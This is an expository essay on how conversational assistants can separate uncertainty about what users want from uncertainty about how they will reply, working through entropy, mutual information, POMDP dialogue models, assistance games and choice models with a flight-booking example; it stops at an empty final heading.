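# Separating uncertainty about what users want from uncertainty about how they will react

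## What are the two uncertainties, and how do they differ?

A conversational assistant may not know what its user wants (value uncertainty) or what the user will say or do next (reaction uncertainty). What people want affects what they say, but either uncertainty can be large while the other is zero. If designers confuse the two, their assistant may pester users whose wishes are already clear, or take a polite reply as proof that it did the right thing.

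Suppose a user asks for a flight to London. The user wants either the cheapest flight or the fastest, and the assistant gives each a probability of 0.5. Booking the right flight is worth 10 points and booking the wrong one is worth 0. Showing both is worth 6, because the user gets the right flight but has to do some of the work. Guessing is worth 5 on average, so showing both is better. The assistant can also ask "price or time?" first. The answer is wrong with probability e, for example because the user misreads the question or taps the wrong button.

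Those two probabilities of 0.5 form a probability distribution over values, which is a list of everything the user might want, with weights that add up to 1. Each item is usually written θ. The assistant's current distribution is called its belief, and each turn of the conversation can change it. This example uses two items to keep the arithmetic simple, but a more realistic list would include many trade-offs, such as how much this traveller would pay to save an hour.

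Shannon entropy, the standard measure from information theory, expresses the spread of a distribution as one number. The formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, and the result is in bits. Two equally likely options have an entropy of 1 bit, four have 2 bits, and certainty has 0. A belief split 0.9 to 0.1 has an entropy of 0.469 bits. The formula also applies to a distribution over replies, so uncertainty about what users want and uncertainty about how they will react are measured in the same unit, which makes them easy to confuse.

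Entropy doesn't measure how much is at stake. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) treats it as one case of a broader measure, the loss a decision-maker expects from the best action available under its current belief. That expected loss is the entropy when the task is to state probabilities and the penalty is logarithmic, and the variance when the task is to guess a number and the penalty is the squared error. On the flight example's scale, the uncertainty is 4 points, because the best available action earns 6 and an assistant that knew the answer would earn 10. The advantage of measuring in bits is that they add up, so one can calculate how much of the uncertainty about a reply is uncertainty about values.

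### Four combinations

| | The reaction is predictable | The reaction is hard to predict |
|---|---|---|
| **The assistant knows the values** | The user has taken the cheapest fare on every trip and always replies "yes, book it". | The user wants the cheapest fare, and it has sold out. On hearing this the user may swear, ask about Thursday, give up or go quiet. |
| **The assistant does not know the values** | The user will certainly say "thanks", whichever flight the assistant books. | The user, who never answers wrongly, is about to reply to "price or time?" |

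The assistant has one bit of value uncertainty and no reaction uncertainty about the user who always says "thanks". In the sold-out fare example, the assistant knows exactly what the user wants from the booking but cannot tell how they will react to the news.

People without a firm preference also belong in the top right cell, provided the assistant knows this. *Vision* (An, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) discusses home assistants that act unprompted, and points out that a user may find several options equally acceptable, so inconsistent choices do not always call for more personalisation. It also mentions users who decide based on factors the assistant cannot observe. Those users do want something in particular on each occasion, so value uncertainty remains, even though their choices may look just as erratic.

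Game theorists draw a similar distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) separates strategic uncertainty, about what the other players will do, from incomplete information, which includes not knowing their payoffs. In a Bayesian game, the standard model of incomplete information, a player who learns the others' payoffs is by convention certain of their rational choices. This leaves the top right cell empty. The convention fits conversation poorly, because two people with the same wishes can phrase them, or complain, in very different ways.

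The entry also quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, for whom other agents' utilities matter only as information that helps to predict their actions. That seems right for a chess player but cannot be right for an assistant, because the user's values determine whether the assistant has succeeded. The user who says "thanks" either way still ends up with an outcome worth either 10 or 0.

### How much of the doubt about a reply concerns values

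To predict the user's reply from a belief about their values, the assistant needs a response model, which gives the probability of each reply given those values and what the assistant has just done. In the flight example, the response model is that a user who wants the cheapest flight says "price" with probability 1 − e and "time" with probability e, and a user who wants the fastest does the reverse.

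The agent in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) holds several hypotheses about what the user's question means. For each one, a language model simulates a user with that meaning in mind and predicts a one-sentence answer to a possible clarifying question. If the clarifying question doesn't apply to that meaning, the simulated user answers "That is irrelevant." The agent stores the possible meanings separately from the predicted replies.

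Averaging the response model over the belief gives the overall forecast:

p(reply) = Σ p(θ) × p(reply given θ)

Its entropy, H(reply), is the reaction uncertainty. To split it, start with the entropy of values and reply taken together, which equals the entropy of the values plus whatever doubt about the reply remains once the values are fixed:

H(values, reply) = H(values) + H(reply given values)

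The mutual information between values and reply is the amount by which their separate entropies overlap:

I(values; reply) = H(values) + H(reply) − H(values, reply)

Put the first equation into the second, and H(values) cancels:

**H(reply) = I(values; reply) + H(reply given values)**

The mutual information is the part of the reaction uncertainty that comes from the assistant not knowing the user's values. H(reply given values) is the part that would remain if the assistant knew them. These quantities all depend on the conversation so far and on the assistant's latest move, so asking the same user a different question splits the reaction uncertainty differently.

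In the flight example, the user says "price" with probability 0.5(1 − e) + 0.5e, which is 0.5 whatever e is. The reply therefore always has 1 bit of uncertainty, and e only changes how much of it comes from uncertainty about what the user wants and how much from uncertainty about how they will react.

| Chance of a wrong answer (e) | Reaction uncertainty | Share that concerns values | Residual reaction uncertainty |
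|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0.1 | 1 bit | 0.531 bits | 0.469 bits |
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

At e = 0.5, the user's reply is no more informative than a coin toss. An assistant that measured only how unpredictable the reply was could not distinguish this user from one who always answers correctly.

Mutual information is symmetric, so it also measures how much the reply is expected to reduce uncertainty about the user's values. At e = 0.1, an answer moves the belief from 0.5 to 0.9 in favour of one flight, and the belief's entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.469. The expected fall, 0.531 bits, is the information gain. The remaining uncertainty about values equals the residual reaction uncertainty here only because values and reply both start at 1 bit. With the user who always says "thanks", the uncertainty about values stays at 1 bit after the reply, while the residual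 reaction uncertainty is 0.

This symmetry is useful in active learning, where a system chooses which data to collect. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) wanted to pick the query that would most reduce the entropy of a model's parameters. Calculating this directly requires a new belief about the parameters for every possible answer to every possible query. They rearranged the expression into the answer's entropy minus its average entropy under each parameter setting, which requires only the current belief. The best query is one where the overall prediction is uncertain but each parameter setting gives a confident prediction. This happens when the confident predictions disagree, so the method is called Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD.

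For the flight booking, BALD gives "price or time?" a score of 0.531 at e = 0.1. Suppose the assistant could instead ask whether the user would like to hear a fact about London, and that half of all users would say yes, whichever flight they want. That reply is just as unpredictable, but the question scores zero. A rule based only on the entropy of the reply would rank the two questions equally. Houlsby and colleagues make this criticism of maximum entropy sampling, an older method that omits the second term. Omitting it is harmless when every query is equally noisy, but otherwise the method can keep choosing the noisiest queries.

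The split is exact under the assistant's model, but that model may be wrong. Suppose the assistant assumes the user answers wrongly 10% of the time (e = 0.1), when the true rate is 30%. The reply then carries only 0.119 bits about the user's values, but the assistant will treat it as 0.531 bits and become far too confident about what the user wants.

### What remains once the values are known

Machine-learning researchers distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the thing predicted, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a coin and a Swahili word. Before a coin lands, nobody can say whether it will show heads or tails, and more study of the coin will not help. Someone who knows no Swahili may be equally unsure whether "kichwa"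 means head or tail, but can find out from a dictionary.

Residual reaction uncertainty usually contains some of each. Part of it is response noise, the variation in a user's behaviour that would remain even if the assistant knew everything stable about that person. The rest is ignorance of how this person tends to respond, and the assistant can reduce it by getting to know them. Writing "style" for those tendencies, the residual splits just as the reply's entropy did:

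H(reply given values) = I(style; reply given values) + H(reply given values and style)

Suppose half of all users are careful and never answer "price or time?" wrongly, while the other half are careless and answer wrongly one time in five. A new user then has a 0.1 chance of answering wrongly, and the residual is 0.469 bits, as before. If the assistant knew which sort of user it had, the residual would be 0 for a careful user and 0.722 bits for a careless one, or 0.361 on average. The difference, 0.108 bits, is learnable. The assistant can't learn how careful a user is from one answer alone, because careful and careless users say "price" equally often. It has to compare the answer with something else, such as the flight the user finally picks or a second answer to the same question.

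Sometimes the entire residual is learnable. Some people hear "price or time?" as "which matters more to you?", while others hear "which are you willing to give up?" If the assistant thinks the two readings are equally likely, an answer of "price" does not favour either flight, and the entire bit is residual. The residual is the same for the coin-tosser at e = 0.5, but this user's answers are not random. Once the assistant finds out how this user reads the question, every later answer is fully informative. So neither reaction uncertainty nor the residual is the same thing as aleatoric uncertainty.

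An assistant designed to learn values has to keep style out of its score. Houlsby and colleagues divide a model's parameters into those of interest and "nuisance" parameters, and average over the nuisance ones before calculating any entropies. With the mix of careful and careless users, the score for "price or time?" is then 0.531 bits. Scoring values and style together would give 0.639 bits, but the extra 0.108 would be information about how careful the person is, which does not help to choose the flight.

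The same problem arises whenever a system reports a single likelihood. An and colleagues compare two equally strong predictions, one based on a long record of the user's behaviour and the other mostly on patterns from other people. A 50% forecast based on a hundred of the user's own trips may reflect real variability, while the same forecast for a new customer reflects the assistant's ignorance. They suggest that an assistant might go ahead with an easily reversed action in the first situation and ask the user in the second. Their vision paper does not test this suggestion, but the distinction does not depend on an experiment.

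### Doubt about values that no reply would remove

The information a reply gives about values cannot exceed the reply's entropy. A yes-or-no answer reveals at most 1 bit, however many possibilities the belief covers, and a "thanks" that was certain to come reveals nothing. At e = 0.5 the reply has plenty of entropy but still reveals nothing, because it is as random as a coin toss. Even ten thousand such replies would leave the belief at 0.5 and 0.5.

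Young (2026) built a formal version of this situation in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. A hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. All the training data come from one place, where every label is a fair coin toss unrelated to the bit. The system must predict a label at a second place, where the label equals the bit. The uncertainty stays at one full bit no matter how much data the system gets from the first place, but a single observation from the second place removes it.

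In the flight example, an assistant that learns nothing from a user's words can still learn about the user's values by showing both flights and seeing which one the user books. If it always books the flight itself and waits for a thank-you, it never sees that choice, and it will be as uncertain about the user's values after a year as it was on the first day.

Sometimes the user cannot supply the missing fact either. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, note that people can usually say what task they have in mind but may not know the background details that the right answer depends on. Someone who has never taken the overnight flight may not know whether they would mind it. They can truthfully answer "I don't know", and the assistant still cannot tell what would suit them.

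### Why the labels swap

Value uncertainty looks clearly epistemic, since the user knows the answer and the assistant does not. Much of the literature agrees. Classical active learning treats mutual information, which measures disagreement between hypotheses, as the epistemic term and the average entropy within each hypothesis as the aleatoric term. Researchers follow the same convention when they treat disagreement in an ensemble of reward models, the networks that score an assistant's responses, as a sign of ignorance. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026) likewise uses "epistemic" for doubt about whether a user's stated preference still holds.

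Other researchers use the two terms the other way round. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) starts from questions such as "Who is the president of this country?" Its method generates several clarifications, such as "this country" meaning the US, has the language model answer under each one, and measures how much the answers disagree. The formula has the same form as BALD's, with clarifications in place of model parameters, but here disagreement counts as aleatoric. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the two uncertainties are "swapped". *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) follows them in labelling doubt about the user's goal aleatoric. It presents PROUR, an agent designed to choose between asking the user and checking a database. Both papers measure the entropy of the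 system's own answer or next action, not of the user's reply, so their figures would not measure reaction uncertainty under any label.

Neither camp is mistaken, because each has a different source of new information in mind. Hou and colleagues call ambiguity irreducible because no amount of training would tell a language model which country the user meant. An assistant that can ask needs only one short question to find out. Young argues that whether an uncertainty is reducible always depends on how new data is acquired. More records of other travellers' bookings will not show what this traveller wants today.

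Engineers reached a similar view earlier. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) calls an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it and aleatory if not, so the label partly describes the modeller's plans. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) points out that even the roll of a die can count as a purely physical process.

Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic is especially likely to change during a conversation. Kirchhof and colleagues consider a chatbot partway through an exchange. If the transcript is fixed, nothing in it will resolve the remaining doubt, so the doubt is aleatoric. If the chatbot can ask one more question, the same doubt is epistemic. It becomes aleatoric again if the chatbot decides to stop asking, even though nothing about the user has changed.

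Researchers who agree on what to call an uncertainty sometimes disagree about how much of it there is. Kirchhof and colleagues describe a learner that has narrowed many hypotheses down to two opposites, which is roughly the assistant's position before it asks "price or time?" The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement between the hypotheses, but close to zero if it means the number of hypotheses left. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, find that researchers still redefine the terms from study to study, sometimes in contradictory ways.

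Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty are also hard to estimate separately in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a benchmark of image classifiers in which the two estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. Saying whether the assistant is unsure of the user's values, the next reply, or this person's way of answering is safer, because those descriptions stay the same when a new question becomes possible.

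## How can a model of conversation keep the two apart?

A designer can keep the two uncertainties apart by splitting the model into a belief about what the user wants and a response model of how the user will react. Researchers in dialogue systems, preference elicitation and robotics have built models this way, usually using a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

### Decisions with a hidden state

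A POMDP describes an agent that has to act repeatedly without seeing everything that matters. In the flight example, its parts are:

- the hidden state, which is whether the user wants the cheapest flight or the fastest;
- the actions, which are asking "price or time?", booking either flight, or showing both;
- the observation, which is the user's answer;
- the reward, which is 10 for the right flight, 0 for the wrong one and 6 for showing both;
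- the belief, which starts at 0.5 for each hidden state.

The designer must also specify the probability of each observation in each state, and the probability that an action changes the state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on the whole history. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every possible belief, and solving a POMDP means finding a policy with the highest expected total reward.

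After each reply the assistant updates its belief with Bayes' rule. It multiplies the old probability of each θ by the chance that a user with those values would have replied that way, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the user answers "price" and the chance of a wrong answer, e, is 0.1:

| | Wants the cheapest | Wants the fastest |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before the answer | 0.5 | 0.5 |
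| Chance of answering "price" | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Product of the two | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Belief after the answer (product ÷ 0.5) | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Booking the cheapest flight is now worth 9 points on average, so it beats showing both. If the assistant asked again, a second answer of "price" would raise its belief to 0.988, while "time" would cancel the first answer and return the belief to 0.5. Both figures assume that mistakes are independent. Someone who misreads the question once may well misread it the same way again, in which case the second answer adds little information.

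The table lists the belief and the response model in separate rows, but the last row depends on both. If e were 0.3, the same answer from the same user would move the belief only to 0.7.

### What the user wants, says and is heard to say

Early voice systems also often misheard callers. Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013), in *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*, put the word error rate at 15% to 30% in many real settings, such as cars and public places. If a system booked a ticket to the wrong city, it might have misjudged what the caller wanted, the caller might have misspoken, or the speech recogniser might have got the word wrong.

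*Factored Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes for Dialogue Management* (Williams, Poupart and Young, 2005) separates what users want from how they will react by splitting the hidden state into three parts: the user's goal, the user's latest action (what the person actually said) and the state of the dialogue, such as which details the user has already confirmed. The system sees none of these directly and receives only the recogniser's output.

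The transition probability then splits into three factors. In words, with a prime marking the new turn:

**p(goal′, action′, dialogue′ given the old state and the machine's move) =**
**p(goal′ given goal, machine's move)**
**× p(action′ given goal′, machine's move)**
**× p(dialogue′ given dialogue, action′, machine's move)**

Williams and colleagues call the first factor the user goal model, which allows for people changing their minds. The second, the user action model, is the response model. The third tracks the conversation. A separate observation function, p(heard′ given action′), describes the recogniser's mistakes.

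The belief update combines all four. Here k is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1:

**b′(goal′, action′, dialogue′) = k × p(heard′ given action′) × p(action′ given goal′, machine's move) × Σ p(goal′ given goal, machine's move) × p(dialogue′ given dialogue, action′, machine's move) × b(goal, action, dialogue)**

The sum runs over every old goal, action and dialogue state.

In the flight example, e belongs to the user action model, because it covers misreading the question or tapping the wrong button. If the user speaks the answer instead, and the recogniser swaps "price" and "time" one time in ten, the system receives "price" from someone who wants the cheapest flight with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. Its belief therefore rises to 0.82 instead of 0.9. A perfect recogniser would raise the belief to 0.9 but no higher, since the remaining doubt comes from the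 user's own mistakes. If users also had a 5% chance of changing their minds before the next turn, a belief of 0.9 would fall to 0.86 even with no new input.

Splitting the model also makes it easier to build. A designer can estimate the user action model by counting how often people said each thing in recorded dialogues, given their goal and the machine's previous move. Williams and colleagues point out that the recordings need to include varied machine behaviour. If the recorded system always opened with the same question, the data would not include answers to any other opening question.

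Williams and colleagues ran their test on a simulated ticket desk with three cities, which allows six journeys. The user could say 18 different things, including nothing at all, and the dialogue could be in 18 states. Multiplying these gives 1,944 hidden states, and they added one more for the end of the call. All journeys were equally likely at the start, and the user's goal never changed. They set the response probabilities by hand from their experience of usability testing, so that the simulated caller usually cooperated, varied the wording, and sometimes didn't respond.

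The system gained 10 points for submitting the right ticket and lost 10 for submitting the wrong one. It lost 5 for giving up, 3 for asking the caller to confirm something they had never mentioned, and 1 for most other turns. A planning algorithm then searched for a good policy.

They compared the result with a fully observable version, an ordinary Markov decision process with 11 states that stored only the most recent value recognized for each city. The POMDP system scored higher at every recognition error rate they tried, from 0 to 65%, and its lead grew as recognition got worse. They also wrote three dialogue managers by hand. One asked for both cities, another gave up when it received inconsistent input, and the last confirmed every answer. The POMDP system matched the first two when recognition was perfect and beat all three when it was not. Confirming every answer did worst throughout,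 because the extra turns lowered the score more than the extra certainty raised it.

The POMDP system did better because it kept conflicting evidence instead of discarding it. For example, if it recognized Boston, then Austin, then Boston again, it could choose Boston because two of the three results agreed. It also performed reasonably well at error rates it had not trained for. These results are good evidence for keeping a belief over goals, but weak evidence that the response model was right. The simulated callers followed the same hand-set probabilities that the system used to interpret them, so the experiment could not show what happens when real people answer differently.

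The structure also applies beyond the toy problem. Young and colleagues use the same four parts in their review, calling them the observation model, user model, goal transition model and history model. They report that most systems of the time broadly fitted this structure. The main obstacle was the number of states, which could exceed 10 billion even in a moderately large system, so designers grouped goals that the conversation had not yet distinguished, or tracked details such as area and type of food separately.

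### Asking about utilities

Preferences such as how much an hour is worth are harder to list than six possible journeys, because they come in degrees. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) had already replaced the list of goals with a probability density over utility functions. A utility function u assigns every outcome a number from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The density covers every such function and gives more weight to the likelier ones.

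The system can ask questions or make a final decision. Many of Boutilier's questions take the form of a standard gamble. A travel agent might ask, "Would you rather have the slow flight for certain, or a gamble with a 70% chance of your ideal flight and a 30% chance of no trip?" A user who prefers the slow flight gives it a utility of at least 0.7.

People get such questions wrong, so Boutilier adds a response model, Pr(r | q, u), the probability of response r to question q from a user whose true utility function is u. For yes-or-no questions it needs two numbers. The false positive rate is the chance of "yes" when the true answer is no, and the false negative rate is the chance of "no" when the true answer is yes. The update is Bayes' rule again:

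**P(u given r) = Pr(r | q, u) × P(u) ÷ ∫ Pr(r | q, u) P(u) du**

Suppose the slow flight's utility is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The chance that it is 0.7 or more is then 0.3. After a "yes", with both error rates at 3% as in Boutilier's experiments, the chance rises to 0.93. The answer doesn't rule out any value completely, so later answers can still correct a mistake.

The reward depends on u and the final decision, with a penalty for every question. The user's replies matter only as evidence about u, so a "yes" or a pleasant reply earns no reward in itself.

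The response model also lets the system plan several questions ahead, which requires forecasting answers to questions it has not yet asked. In one of Boutilier's examples, six outcomes are arranged in a ring and the user loves two neighbouring ones, but the system does not know which two. Each risky decision leads to one of two neighbouring outcomes with equal probability. There is also a safe decision, worth about 0.75. One answer can narrow the possibilities to two pairs at best, and the best risky decision is then worth 0.725. A system that looks only one question ahead therefore asks nothing and takes the safe decision. Two or three accurate answers would identify the pair and let the system make a decision worth 0.95, with a penalty of 0.02 per question.

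Boutilier's experiments were small and the results preliminary. The solver relied on rough approximations and often got stuck in loops or asked pointless questions. The formulation has remained more useful than the solver.

Boutilier ends by noting that a seller could learn a customer's utility function to predict purchases and maximise its own profit, and that the customer might then want to hide those preferences. The belief and the response model would be the same, but the reward would be the seller's utility instead of the customer's. Keeping the two uncertainties apart therefore doesn't by itself make a system helpful.

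### When the user has a strategy

A customer who hides preferences chooses replies with the system in mind, and so does a helpful user who says "I'm on a tight budget" before anyone asks. Neither of the models above represents this choice, because in both the user's replies follow fixed probabilities.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the user as a player in a game, now usually called an assistance game. A human and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the human observes. The human's policy chooses actions based on θ and the history so far, while the robot's policy uses only the history. Because the robot receives the human's actual reward, the robot gains by learning θ and the human gains by teaching θ to the robot.

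Game theorists had already separated what players want from how they act. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, imagined a lottery before the game that gives each player a type, which fixes the player's payoffs and private information. A full strategy is a function from types to behaviour, so it covers what the player would have done as any other type. Endriss (2024), in the lecture slides *Bayesian Games*, also gives a version in which each type maps to a probability distribution over actions, which is a response model. Similarly, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), the human's policy maps a private preference to an action, and the assistant's policy maps the action it observes to one of its own.

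In these terms, value uncertainty is doubt about the user's type. Residual reaction uncertainty comes from randomness in the user's strategy or from not knowing which strategy the user follows. The two ways of hearing "price or time?" are two different strategies.

Harsanyi's type does not match θ exactly because it is broader. It can include what a player knows or is able to do, so a modeller could put carefulness into a user's type along with their wishes. This is fine as long as the reward depends only on the wishes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Harsanyi's mathematics does not itself require every type to choose optimally, so it allows for a user who taps the wrong button one time in ten.

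Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show how much depends on the strategy with an example about office supplies. The human makes two items, which can be paperclips, staples or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of both. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot starts out believing that θ could equally well be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose the human makes two staples:

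| The human's assumed strategy | What two staples imply | Robot's average estimate of θ |
|---|---|---|
| Make whatever is worth most right now | θ is below 1/2 | 0.25 |
| Make one of each if θ is between 1/3 and 2/3 | θ is below 1/3 | 0.17 |
| Make one of each if θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 | θ is below 41/92 | 0.22 |

The action and the starting belief are the same in every row, yet the robot reaches three different estimates. The last row is the best joint plan. A human with θ at 0.49 slightly prefers staples, but does better by making one of each. This earns 0.02 fewer points immediately, but leads the robot to make 50 of each, worth 50 points, instead of 90 staples, worth 45.9.

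Standard inverse reinforcement learning infers what people want from what they do. It usually assumes that people follow the strategy in the first row, often with some random error added. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that inverse reinforcement learning is the robot's best response to a person who acts as if no robot were there. They also prove that acting this way is not always the person's best response to that robot, so people who understand the system have a reason to act differently from how it assumes they will.

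In the office-supplies example, the robot makes 90 staples whichever estimate it reaches, but *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example where the wrong response model leads to a worse result. A person and a robot take turns adding blocks to build one of two shapes. From the current position, shape A needs a block at the side, while shape B can take a block at the side or on top. The person adds one at the side. A robot that assumes the person is ignoring it reasons that every A-builder would do this but only half of B-builders would. If it began with a probability of 0.2 for A, it raises that to 0.33 and builds B. Whenever the starting probability of A is below one third, the person cannot stop this robot from building B, even if it takes them to be perfectly rational.

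A robot that expects the person to be informative would instead take a block at the side to mean A, because someone who wanted B would have put the block on top, which only B allows. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that, in a certain class of games, this reasoning lets the robot identify the goal from one move. Other alignment researchers have worried that this approach is more fragile because it relies on people choosing their actions to inform. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that it at least makes the robot more responsive to the person. Their evidence is a proof and a small block-building simulation, but they did not study how people behave.

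In a simulated navigation task where a person demonstrates a route, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot did best when it expected a moderate amount of noise in the person's behaviour. A robot that expected purely random behaviour learned nothing, like the assistant at e = 0.5. One that expected perfect behaviour also did badly, because many different values lead to the same perfect route.

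### Turning the game into one agent's problem

Planning is hard when two players each reason about the other. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a single planner could choose both policies by solving a POMDP whose hidden state is the state of the world together with θ. The robot then needs to remember only its belief about θ from the history. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, exponentially reduced the computation required and dropped the requirement that the human be rational, but a planner still cannot choose a real user's policy.

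The practical solution is to fix the user's policy in advance, from data or by assumption, and find the assistant's best response to it. The user then becomes part of the environment, and the assistant faces an ordinary POMDP. For any given θ, the policy gives the probability of each user action, as the user action model did at the ticket desk. The language-model agent in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* also relies on this step. The drawback is that the modelled user adapts to the assistant only in ways the fixed policy already contains.

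In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a much larger problem. In their version of the video game Minecraft, a person builds a house from a plan that the assistant cannot see. The plan is θ, which has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible values. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns a point, and each incorrect one loses a point. The two players do not talk, so the assistant must work out the plan by watching.

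AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, the system that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible future moves. This search requires predicting what happens after each move and how good the result is. In Minecraft, what happens depends on the person's next action, and how good the result is depends on the hidden plan. The neural network therefore has one output that predicts the person's next action and another that predicts the type of block the plan has at every location. The search draws a human action from the first output and calculates the expected reward from the second.

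The action output gives a forecast averaged over all the plans the person might have, so it measures total uncertainty about the reaction. The uncertainty that would remain if the assistant knew the plan is in the human model used for training, which is given the plan.

Laidlaw and colleagues first compared AssistanceZero with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that learns what to do without making these separate predictions. Each assistant worked with the same simulated human on 1,000 unfamiliar houses.

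| | House completed | Actions by the simulated human | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Laidlaw and colleagues think PPO failed because it had to learn to predict the goal and to act on the prediction at the same time, from a very noisy reward. The comparison does not prove that separate predictions made the difference, since AssistanceZero also used search during training. Training the best version of PPO to predict the goal as a side task reduced the assistant's share from 7.2% to 2.8%. Predicting what someone wants seems to be of little use unless the system also uses the prediction to plan.

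They also tested eight models of the human against the recorded actions of five real players. All eight were given the plan, so none of their errors came from not knowing the goal. The two models that maximised reward predicted people badly. The better one had a cross-entropy, a measure of prediction error, of 6.85, against 1.89 for the best model that imitated the recordings. Even 1.89 is only an upper limit on the true residual, since a better model might predict people more accurately. The models that only imitated built too slowly, however, finishing about 41% of a house in ten minutes, while real people finished 80%. A model that combined imitation with planning finished 75%, and training with it produced the best assistants. Training with the reward-maximising models produced the worst assistants, even though those models knew the goal.

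Finally, 16 people each built one house several times: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. They did not know which assistant they had. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 for helpfulness on a five-point scale, the imitator 1.7 and the expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that it learned from corrections. After someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove the rest itself.

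The study was small, and a Minecraft plan is far more definite than most of what people want from a conversation. Laidlaw and colleagues only sketch how the method might work for chatbots, using written task descriptions as θ and a language model to simulate the user.

### What a score leaves out

Many chatbots learn through a simpler method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to score responses from those comparisons, and the chatbot learns to produce responses that score highly. Laidlaw and colleagues note that the conversations compared usually differ only in the last message. They argue that this discourages clarifying questions, because a question rarely looks like the best answer when the people comparing responses don't see what comes after it.

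A system that stores only an action's average score cannot tell why the action got that score, even if the score is accurate. Suppose booking the cheapest flight scores 5. Half of users might give it 10 and half 0, or everyone might find it mediocre. Finding out which kind of user is asking is useful only in the first case, because in the second no answer would change the flight's value. Without a response model, the system also cannot work out which answers a question might bring or what it should do after each.

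A large network trained on whole conversations might learn to track both what users want and how they will react, even if nobody builds in a separate part for each. The mathematics allows this, and PPO could in principle have done it in Minecraft. But designers would have no separate part to inspect or repair. If an airline redesigned its buttons and wrong taps fell from 10% to 2%, the designer of a POMDP assistant would change one number, and an answer of "price" would move the belief to 0.98 instead of 0.9. The designer of a system with only a score would have to collect new comparisons and retrain it.

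## Can a user's behaviour show which uncertainty is which?

In the flight example, the assistant knew in advance how often its user answered wrongly. A real assistant has to estimate that error rate from the same replies it uses to work out what the user wants, and different combinations of wishes and mistakes can produce the same replies. Some other kinds of data help to separate wishes from mistakes, but only if the designer also assumes something about people that their behaviour cannot confirm.

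### Strong preferences and careful answers

Researchers who infer values from choices often start from the logistic choice model. Duncan Luce developed it in psychology and Daniel McFadden in economics, and statisticians call the version for paired comparisons the Bradley–Terry model. If u(A) and u(B) are the values a person places on two options, the probability that they choose A is:

**P(A) = σ(β(u(A) − u(B)))**

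The logistic function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−x)) turns any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 at 0, 0.73 at 1 and 0.9 at 2.2. The number β describes how closely the person's choices follow their values. At β = 0 they choose at random, and the larger β is, the more reliably they choose the option they value more.

Choices reveal only the product of β and the gap in value. Someone with a gap of 1 and a β of 1 chooses A 73% of the time. So does someone with a gap of 10 and a β of 0.1, who cares ten times as much but chooses far more carelessly. Recording the same choice a thousand more times would measure the 73% more precisely but wouldn't show which person the assistant is dealing with.

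For a single user, this may not matter much, because multiplying all their values by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged. Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, with unlimited data, an algorithm that assumes the wrong β still ranks every course of action correctly. Their proof is for Boltzmann rationality, which extends the logistic model to sequences of actions.

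In a short conversation, however, setting β too high makes the assistant overconfident, just as setting e too low does. The scale also matters when the assistant weighs a user's preference against something measured separately, such as the nuisance of another question, or compares the strength of different users' preferences. If it assumes everyone has the same β, it will conclude that careful people have stronger preferences.

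The logistic model also assumes that noise is symmetric, so that a person's mood is as likely to favour A unduly as B. Without some such assumption, choices don't reveal which option a person prefers, as *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) explains. Suppose A seems better to someone by 1 point on 73% of occasions, and B seems better by 5 points on the other 27%. They usually choose A, but on average they value B more, by 0.62 points.

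### Three explanations for 73%

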